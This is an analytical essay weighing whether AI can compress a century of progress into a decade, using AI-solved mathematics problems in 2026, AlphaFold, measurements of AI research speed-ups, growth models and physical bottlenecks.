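Kurchatov and Samsung's engineers both knew that their goal was reachable and roughly how to reach it. People at the frontier know neither, and may spend years on something impossible. But AI could make frontier progress more like catch-up if many discoveries are already implicit in published research. Amodei expects there are hundreds of these in biology.

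In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called such discoveries "undiscovered public knowledge," according to the online essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* His best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. He found about 2,000 articles on the syndrome and about 1,000 on fish oil, with almost no connection between the two groups. The Raynaud's articles linked the syndrome to thick blood and sticky platelets, the cells that form clots, and the fish oil articles reported that fish oil improved both. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help patients, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some of them.

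Many more such links probably exist. Scientists specialise because nobody can read everything, whereas an AI system can read across fields. Important findings, such as Fermi's splitting of uranium and the bacterial system behind CRISPR, have also gone unused for years. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who search for such links by computer, describe several kinds of hidden knowledge, including some that nobody has yet tackled with machine learning. AI has already found important results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without an experiment.

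In most other fields, someone has to test each proposed link, and there could be far too many to test. Suppose the scientific literature covers 10,000 topics, which form about 50 million pairs. If one pair in 10,000 has a real link to discover, there are 5,000 discoveries to make. An AI that recognised all 5,000 and correctly rejected 99.9% of the other pairs would still propose about 50,000 false links, so laboratories would have to run about 11 tests for each discovery. This would be far better than testing pairs at random, but Samsung didn't need to test whether a 256K chip was possible because it already knew.

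Published papers also leave out much of what people need to know. *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature*, a blog post from the AI research tool company Elicit, distinguishes forgotten papers, which a reader can recover, from company secrets and skills learned only by practice. Samsung got some of this missing knowledge by training its engineers abroad and hiring experienced people. An AI seeking a new discovery can't hire experts in it, because there are none yet. Other facts are missing because nobody has measured them. In 1971, for example, nobody could have learned from the literature which enzyme causes chronic myeloid leukaemia.

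Even a large stock of hidden discoveries would run down, much as South Korea's stock of foreign technology to adopt did. Suppose the stock holds 30 years' worth of ordinary progress and AI uses it up in five years, a compression factor of 6. To complete a century of progress in a decade, AI would then have to produce the other 70 years' worth in the next five years, a factor of 14, with the easiest discoveries gone. Each new finding would add to the stock because it could be combined with what scientists already know, but in experimental fields the stock could grow only as fast as laboratories confirmed the findings.

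## What AI has sped up so far

AI has sped up mathematics more than any other field. Mathematicians can test an idea without a laboratory, so mathematics is also a good place to look for discoveries hidden in existing knowledge. AI has predicted the shapes of most known proteins, but this has not yet led to many new drugs. AI companies give mixed accounts of how much their own systems speed up their research, and economists can barely detect AI's effect in the productivity figures.

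### Open problems in mathematics

In July 2025 the best AI system could solve about 5% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The people who write such tests already know the answers, but over the next two months AI systems made frontier progress by solving problems that nobody had solved before.

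On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The next morning, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. The table lists the best-known results that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Result | What it settled |
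|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis false | A famous logic puzzle does not need exponential time |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis true | How far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value |
| 23 November | Valiant's conjecture true | One basic formula of algebra is much harder to compute than a very similar one |
| 24 November | Strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | The number of steps need not grow with the number of digits in the data |
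| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture false | Some many-sided shapes have corners that are extremely far apart |

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as chance would allow. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of their number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

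Linear programming means finding the best mix of quantities within fixed limits, such as how much of each fuel a refinery should make. Efficient methods have existed since 1979, but in theory they could need more steps when the numbers in the data had more digits. OpenAI's new algorithm removes this dependence. An older approach, the simplex method, represents the possible mixes as a shape with many flat sides and moves along its edges from corner to corner. OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges always exists.

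In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming the two big open problems in optimization, but thinks the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape it covers has so many dimensions that no one could write the number out in digits, and real simplex software uses tricks that the theory leaves out.

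Some of the October proofs combined known ideas in new ways. One concerned how many colours it takes to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven, until Aubrey de Grey ruled out four in 2018 with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's system ruled out five by finding a new use for a class of colourings that mathematicians had studied for decades. Gasarch had first assumed that the system had searched for a larger network (*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, 2026).

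### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of a row of on-off switches satisfies every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting satisfies the rule if it puts at least one of the three in its named position. Engineers can translate many practical problems, including some in chip design and scheduling, into this form.

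The obvious method is to try every setting. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so *n* switches have 2^n settings. Ten switches have 1,024, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods rule out many settings at once, but before October the best still took roughly 2^(0.4n) steps. At that rate, 300 switches would take about 2^120 steps.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some number *c* above zero. If this is right, researchers might get *c* down from 0.4 to 0.1 or 0.01, but never to zero.

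OpenAI's method has no such floor. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the method's exponent as a constant times *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*). Dividing by *n* gives the exponent per switch, which would have to stay above *c* if the hypothesis were true. The table shows how the exponent per switch changes as the puzzle grows, using base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1.

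| Number of switches | Exponent per switch |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) | 0.75 |
| 2^256 (a number with 78 digits) | 0.50 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 |

The exponent per switch falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any given *c*, but it falls so slowly that the method is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules. No computer could store a puzzle that large.

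The refutation matters mainly to theorists, who had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those arguments no longer work, although their conclusions may still be true. Computational Complexity notes that the new method does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It also leaves open the most famous question in the field, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

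### How many years of mathematics did AI save?

A problem's age is a poor guide to how much longer it would have stayed open. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old, but nobody could have proved it this way in 1859, because the proof builds on later work that human mathematicians did at human speed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

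There is some evidence that mathematicians were not about to solve the problems without AI. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running two online projects in which groups of mathematicians worked together, one on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and the other on a problem about families of sets in 2015 and 2016. Neither group solved its problem. OpenAI later released solutions to both on the same day. The title of Gasarch's post suggests that he had not expected to see some of the October results in his lifetime.

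The Exponential Time Hypothesis might have survived even longer, because people who believe a statement have little reason to spend years trying to refute it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why experts believed two similar conjectures. The first reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, with the caveat that this "is not mathematical evidence".

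But a mathematician working without AI may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a Stanford professor posted a 940-page draft by that mathematician, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it. If Masullo or someone else could have fixed the problems, AI may have saved only a few years.

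The next table shows the compression factor for the Riemann hypothesis under three guesses about how long people would otherwise have taken. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, taken as six in the table.

| Further years people would have needed | Factor counted from the start of the AI work | Factor counted from 50 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 3.0 |

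The figures in the middle column are far higher than any from the crash programmes. Those in the right-hand column are similar to the figures for the atomic bomb and the Covid-19 vaccines when the count includes the groundwork for each.

Fortnow's comparison gives a rough compression factor for a whole field. In July 2025, AI could solve only 5% of the hardest test problems. If it produced 30 years of progress between then and October 2026, the compression factor was 24. This is more than MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast requires, but the estimate rests on one expert's first impression and counts only the problems AI solved, not the 90% or more it failed to solve.

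Two rival companies have achieved this speed-up, so it did not depend on one company's luck. Anthropic posted a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), about a day after OpenAI posted one. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes how both companies released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem since the late 1970s, on the same day. The companies may have timed their announcements to match, but each had to have a proof ready.

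### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians can check results this quickly because of programs such as Lean. Someone writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the ones before.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version written for people. Volunteers checked it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, proves exactly that statement, and ran without errors on dozens of people's computers. Several independently written proof-checking programs then accepted the proof.

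Preparing a proof for Lean can be harder than checking it. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step that was very complicated to express in Lean, though it was so obvious that its author had not mentioned it when explaining the proof to human readers. AI is now taking over this work too. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean version of a result he had used to illustrate the difficulty.

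The checkers can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found a spate of bugs in them during 2026, and that programmers responded by writing checkers with their own proofs of correctness. Still, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, whereas several without one had been wrong.

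People take much longer to understand the proofs. *OpenAI Used AI to Refute a Foundational Hypothesis of Computer Science* (Xu, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the refutation completely unreadable. Outside experts rewrote it before its release. They planned to produce a fully readable proof, then hold an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another that appeared a month later. For the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson expects explaining and reconstructing the ideas to take years.

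This delay matters if people are the ones applying the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some of practical value. AI might apply the ideas before people understand them, but until people or AI apply them, decades of progress in mathematics add almost nothing to the economy's productivity.

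### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists used to find these shapes mainly by experiment, often with X-ray crystallography. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that each one took months or years of work, and that biologists had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose amino acid sequences they knew.

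AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, usually in minutes or hours. In a 2020 contest, the organisers compared its predictions with unpublished experimental structures. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was less than the width of a carbon atom, and about a third of the next best method's. By July 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

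At the earlier pace of about 100,000 protein structures in 50 years, measuring 200 million would have taken 100,000 years. Like the atomic bomb's 7,000 years of progress in explosives, this figure is not a meaningful compression factor. Nobody would have measured all those proteins, many of which closely resemble one another, and some of the predictions are poor. A more sober comparison comes from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2021), which found that experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%.

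AlphaFold learned from experimentally determined protein structures that biologists had been collecting in a public database since 1971. A field without decades of well-organised measurements could not have produced a similar system so quickly. Biologists still check important predictions in the laboratory. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared some predictions with experimental data and found that many matched closely, but others were wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were very high. They recommended treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

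AlphaFold can speed up the start of drug development. Ren and colleagues (2023) used it, together with other AI tools, to look for a drug against a protein that is involved in liver cancer and whose structure nobody had measured. Within 30 days, and after making only seven candidates, they found a molecule that attached to the protein. But it attached weakly, and a drug company would still have to improve such a molecule, test it in animals and run trials in people.

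No drug that began with an AlphaFold structure had won approval by the end of 2025. That is expected, since new drugs usually take ten years or more and a project that started when DeepMind released the system in July 2021 would now be less than five and a half years old. But it also shows how little a faster first step shortens the whole process. If a drug takes 12 years and finding the protein's structure takes one of them, an AlphaFold that did that year's work instantly would give a compression factor of only 1.09.

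AlphaFold could help more by reducing the number of drugs that fail in human trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter these trials are never approved. If a better understanding of proteins raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

### AI research

AI companies use their own systems to develop the next ones. If this speeds up their work enough, better AI could help build still better AI in a software feedback loop. Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of this work in several ways.

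OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, looked at research tasks that staff gave its AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers models to users.

A success rate of 46% does not mean that research goes 46% faster. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task after all. The average time is then:

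0.5 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.1 hours

This is a compression factor of 1.4. With March's success rate of 23%, the same calculation gives 2.8 hours and a factor of less than 1.1. But if checking takes 90 minutes instead of 30, even October's agents save no time.

Research also includes work that nobody hands to an agent, which might include waiting for experiments to run or deciding what to try next. If the tasks that agents do take up 40% of a project's time, and agents speed them up by a factor of 1.4, the whole project goes only about 1.13 times as fast.

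The success rate could also understate the benefit. Researchers can run many agents at once and give them jobs nobody would otherwise have time for. As agents improve, staff may trust them with harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents became more useful.

Choosing good experiments may matter more than finishing short tasks, because AI companies have limited computing power for testing ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks. The AI models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

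Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If so, it rose about tenfold in ten months, and the best model in December 2025 was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. This is stronger evidence about research ability than a success rate on routine tasks. But the sample was small, at eight tasks, and none required the models to choose a research direction for a whole company or make an idea work in a huge training run.

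Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's own index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one new model's above-trend result to more computing power and investment.

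A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help made up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress would then have stayed steady, but it would have been slower without AI.

An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, though, because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research group METR, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of their effect today, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust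 impressions.

### Productivity in the wider economy

So far, AI has raised American output mainly through companies' spending on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it to produce more. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

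Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require growth of 13% a year. At that rate, Furman's 0.6% would take less than three weeks, even if all of it were a productivity gain.

AI has raised productivity in particular jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems an hour. But if jobs that made up 10% of the economy became 15% more productive, total output would rise by only about 1.5%, a one-time gain. Much larger growth would require AI to improve most kinds of work and to keep improving them every year.

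The effect may also take time to appear, because companies have to reorganise their work and train their staff. A rapid switch to new products can lower productivity at first, as it did in wartime factories. Furman's figures are therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by late 2026, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

### Experiments and the cost of checking

The speed-ups are largest where researchers need few physical experiments and can check results cheaply.

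| Field | Need for physical experiments | How people check results | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | A computer checks the proof, sometimes within a day | Very large |
| Protein structures | None to make a prediction, but many to train the AI | Comparison with measured structures | Very large for structures, small for drugs |
| AI research | Little, but many costly computer experiments | Tests of the finished model, and often a large training run | Disputed |
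| Wider economy | A great deal | Sales and statistics, often years later | Small |

When results are easy to check, people can quickly accept good ones and throw out bad ones, so an AI that fails nine times out of ten can still be very useful. OpenAI could give its system thousands of open problems and release only the solutions. A drug company cannot work like this, because each wrong answer may take years of trials to identify. Easy checking also makes it easier to train AI, because developers can let a system attempt millions of problems and reward it automatically for correct answers.

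The pattern has other possible explanations. Mathematicians publish lists of precise unsolved problems, while a company trying to become more productive first has to work out what its problem is. The fields also run on different timescales. A proof counts as progress the day it appears, but a drug discovered that day would not reach patients until the late 2030s.

Research can be slow even without physical experiments. AI experiments run entirely on computers, and AI companies have strong reasons to speed them up. But a small experiment may not show whether an idea will work in a full-sized model, and training a full-sized model can take months and cost a great deal of money.

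## The case for a century of progress in a decade, and the bottlenecks

So far, AI has greatly sped up mathematics but barely sped up the wider economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think such unevenness would prevent a century of technological progress in a decade. They argue that research effort, the total thinking that people and AI put into research, would grow fast enough to advance technology as a whole even if some fields lagged far behind. Their critics doubt that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, equipment and time.

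### Why research effort could grow so fast

The argument has three premises: AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort, AI will come to do almost all the thinking that research requires, and technology advances as research effort grows.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate of the growth in AI's research effort on the trends of early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing computing power more than tenfold a year. Models that are more efficient to train also tend to need less computing power to run, and companies were expanding the computing power for running them 2.5-fold a year. The number of AI researchers they could run was therefore growing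 about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

Growth this fast can go unnoticed until late. If AI does 1% as much research as people do, at this rate it will do 25% as much a year later and more than six times as much a year after that. Total research effort rises by about a quarter in the first year and almost sixfold in the second. This is another reason not to read much into AI's small effect on the economy so far.

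The forecast doesn't depend on 25-fold growth continuing. In their conservative projection, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training runs stop growing because companies run out of electrical power. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold. That amounts to about 10 million-fold growth in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They later put the low end at 10 billion-fold, which contradicts their table, but the argument works with the smaller number.

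The second premise is harder to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match humanity's combined research effort within two decades, and perhaps within one. Their evidence came mostly from tests of short, well-defined tasks, and they acknowledged that real researchers also must choose directions, work with other teams and wait for experiments. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 are much better evidence, but few other fields have such precisely stated problems. Oxford researcher Toby Ord listed "imagining AI research is just programming" among common mistakes in an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If people still had to do even a few essential kinds of thinking, their pace would limit how much research could speed up.

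Economic history supports the third premise, with a large qualification. More research produces more technology, but each further improvement takes more work. Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates MacAskill and Moorhouse use, found that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

### How much research a century takes

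Economists have an equation for this relationship:

dA/dt = c × R^L × A^(1 − b)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent L measures crowding, and is usually below 1 because more people working at the same time duplicate more of one another's work. At 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, 100 times the effort produces about 30 times the progress. The other exponent, b, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is above 0, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances.

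Rearranging the equation gives a simpler one:

d(A^b)/dt = b × c × R^L

The rise in A^b over any period therefore depends only on the sum of R^L over that period, so a decade produces as much technology as a century if the two sums are equal.

Suppose research effort would normally grow at a rate *n*, and AI makes it grow at a faster rate *m*. If effort starts at 1, it reaches e^(nt) or e^(mt) after *t* years, where e is about 2.718. Adding up R^L gives (e^(100Ln) − 1) ÷ (Ln) for the ordinary century and (e^(10Lm) − 1) ÷ (Lm) for the fast decade. Setting these equal and multiplying both by Ln gives the condition for a century in a decade:

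e^(100Ln) − 1 = (n/m) × (e^(10Lm) − 1)

The exponent b has dropped out because the century and the decade cover the same ideas, which are equally hard to find either way.

With *n* at 4% and no crowding, research effort has to roughly double every year and finish about 900 times as high as it began. The required rise is more than tenfold because the number of researchers also grows about 55-fold over an ordinary century. The table shows how the required rise changes with crowding, and how many years of ordinary progress the conservative 10 million-fold rise would produce.

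| L | Rise in research effort needed for a century in a decade | Ordinary progress from a 10 million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no crowding) | 900-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 27,000-fold | 220 years |
| 0.25 | 32 million-fold | 86 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to rise 600-fold or more. They use an L of 0.75 and a b of 2.4, but their figure is smaller than the table's because they assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold at the start, which makes progress ten times as fast immediately, and then grows by 40% a year. Effort that arrives early has longer to produce results, so the total rise can be smaller. They estimate that the 10 million-fold rise would produce more than 300 years of progress, close to the table's 280.

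If this equation holds, the forecast has a lot of room for error, because the conservative projection falls short of a century only if L is below about 0.27. The bigger doubt is whether the equation still holds when research effort grows fivefold a year. Economists estimated L and b from a period when effort grew by about 4% a year, and laboratories, instruments and factories grew along with the number of researchers. Those data can't show what happens when the amount of thinking grows much faster than the laboratories.

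MacAskill and Moorhouse tried two less favourable versions in their footnotes. In one, researchers first do the work that is easiest to split up, so extra effort helps less and less. A 10 million-fold rise in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than they concede, because progress would be 13 times as fast only at the end of the decade. If effort rose steadily, progress would average about seven times the normal pace, and the decade would bring about 70 years of progress.

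The other version includes physical inputs by defining research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs didn't grow, thinking would have to grow about 80,000-fold for an L of 0.75, still far less than 10 million-fold. But this formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit. A laboratory that lost half its equipment could maintain its research effort by thinking 35% more, and one that lost 99% could do so by thinking about seven times as much. That may be true of some theoretical work but can't be true of a vaccine trial.

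### When AI improves AI

The conservative projection leaves out the software feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the same growth equation to this loop, with A now standing for the efficiency of AI software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort equals computing power multiplied by A. If computing power stays fixed, the equation becomes:

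dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + L − b)

The loop speeds up if L is greater than b, because each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires. If L is smaller than b, the loop fades.

For example, suppose L is 0.75 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes eight months, close to the pace of early 2025. If b is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about three and a half years. If b is 1, each doubling takes 19% longer, and the same improvement takes over sixteen years. With the b of 2.4 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the whole economy, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last.

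Most inventions that help researchers speed up later work only briefly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the 1959 Xerox photocopier, which saved its own designers trips to the library and so slightly sped up work on the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. Software for AI may be different, since estimates from several kinds of software suggest that doubling research effort usually more than doubles performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating feedback loop at roughly even. They also think it could run for a long time, because AI models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood.

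Ord adds a limit that the equation leaves out. Developers need time to design, train and test each new model, and that time can't shrink to nothing. Improving the program that directs a model's work may take seconds, but improving how the model is trained takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology would take decades. Ord expects progress to accelerate while AI cuts these delays, settle at a fast but steady growth rate once it can't cut them much further, and level off as the possible improvements run out. Even a loop that made AI research only ten times as fast would produce a decade of AI progress every year.

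AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. These loops are slower because they require building factories, but Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* explains that better software and chip technology together could drive very fast progress even if software alone could not. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields that help one another advance. They find that automating research offsets diminishing returns and increases how much each field helps the others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in this model can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, but only if automation advances fast enough.

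*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who had published on AI about the chance of explosive technological progress after AI reaches human level. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The answers had barely changed since 2016, despite huge advances in AI, so they probably reflect how researchers judge the theoretical argument more than they reflect recent evidence.

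Even a very strong software loop would mostly add thinking, and the conservative projection already includes far more thinking than the growth equation requires. The loop could start the decade sooner or make AI researchers much more capable, but it wouldn't remove delays in the physical world.

### What more thinking cannot speed up

Amodei compares extra intelligence to extra pilots in an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that can limit progress when intelligence is plentiful.

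| Limit | Example | How AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Find ways to learn from cells what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Help build a larger particle accelerator sooner |
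| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, far ahead | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| People | Laws and habits have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Improve how clinical trials work |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and then to loosen as AI finds ways around them, though some will never disappear. A ten-year forecast depends heavily on how quickly they loosen. If AI needed five years to replace most animal experiments with something faster, half the decade would be over before biologists saw the benefit.

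He still expects a tenfold rise in major biological discoveries. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of these discoveries also came from small projects with low expectations, and most don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once. This is reasonable evidence that good ideas are scarce in biology. But the people who make repeated discoveries may also have the best laboratories and students, and nobody keeps a list of the equally clever projects that failed.

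Rules and institutions may be harder to change than Amodei expects. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of his essay but predicts slower progress because of human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints. Even if AI could design a better clinical trial in an afternoon, a regulator would still have to accept it.

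### The limit on a partial speed-up

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how much a project gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose thinking takes up a share *c* of the project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c/s)

If thinking takes 60% of the time and becomes 1,000 times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.0006), or about 2.5 times. Making thinking a million times as fast would hardly change this, because the other 40% would still take as long.

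| Share of time spent thinking | Compression factor if thinking is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |

AI can make a project ten times as fast only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the project's time or the rest of the work also speeds up. If thinking takes 60% of the time and becomes instant, the remaining work has to become four times as fast.

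The formula applies to a single project, but the rate of progress also depends on how many projects run at once. Suppose every new drug takes eight years to test. If companies test ten times as many drugs, regulators can eventually approve ten times as many a year, although no drug arrives sooner. This is one reason the formula can understate how useful AI would be.

But extra projects help much less when each step depends on the last. Suppose a century of progress in some field consists of ten steps of ten years each, and researchers can't start a step without the results of the previous one. To finish in a decade, they would have to complete each step in one year, however many laboratories work on it. If each step includes a three-year experiment that nobody can shorten, the ten steps take at least thirty years.

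### Weak links

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. Suppose a laboratory needs an idea, a prepared sample and a measurement for each result, and can manage ten of each a week. If AI supplies 10,000 ideas a week, the laboratory still gets only ten results, though they may be better because the scientists can choose the ten best ideas.

In most work, doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At 0, more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another at all, just as extra ideas in the laboratory can't replace missing samples. At 1, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for thinking and equipment. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the economy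 as a whole.

They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity is *σ*, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, this is the same as Amdahl's law with infinitely fast thinking, except that *s* is a share of spending instead of time. The table compares infinitely good software with infinitely good thinking work of every kind. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and they estimate that all thinking work is a third.

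| Elasticity | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A century of progress at the usual pace would raise productivity by about 250%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good thinking raises output by less than 20%, but at 0.75 the gain is close to a century's worth. A fairly small disagreement about elasticity can therefore lead to a large disagreement about how much AI could raise output.

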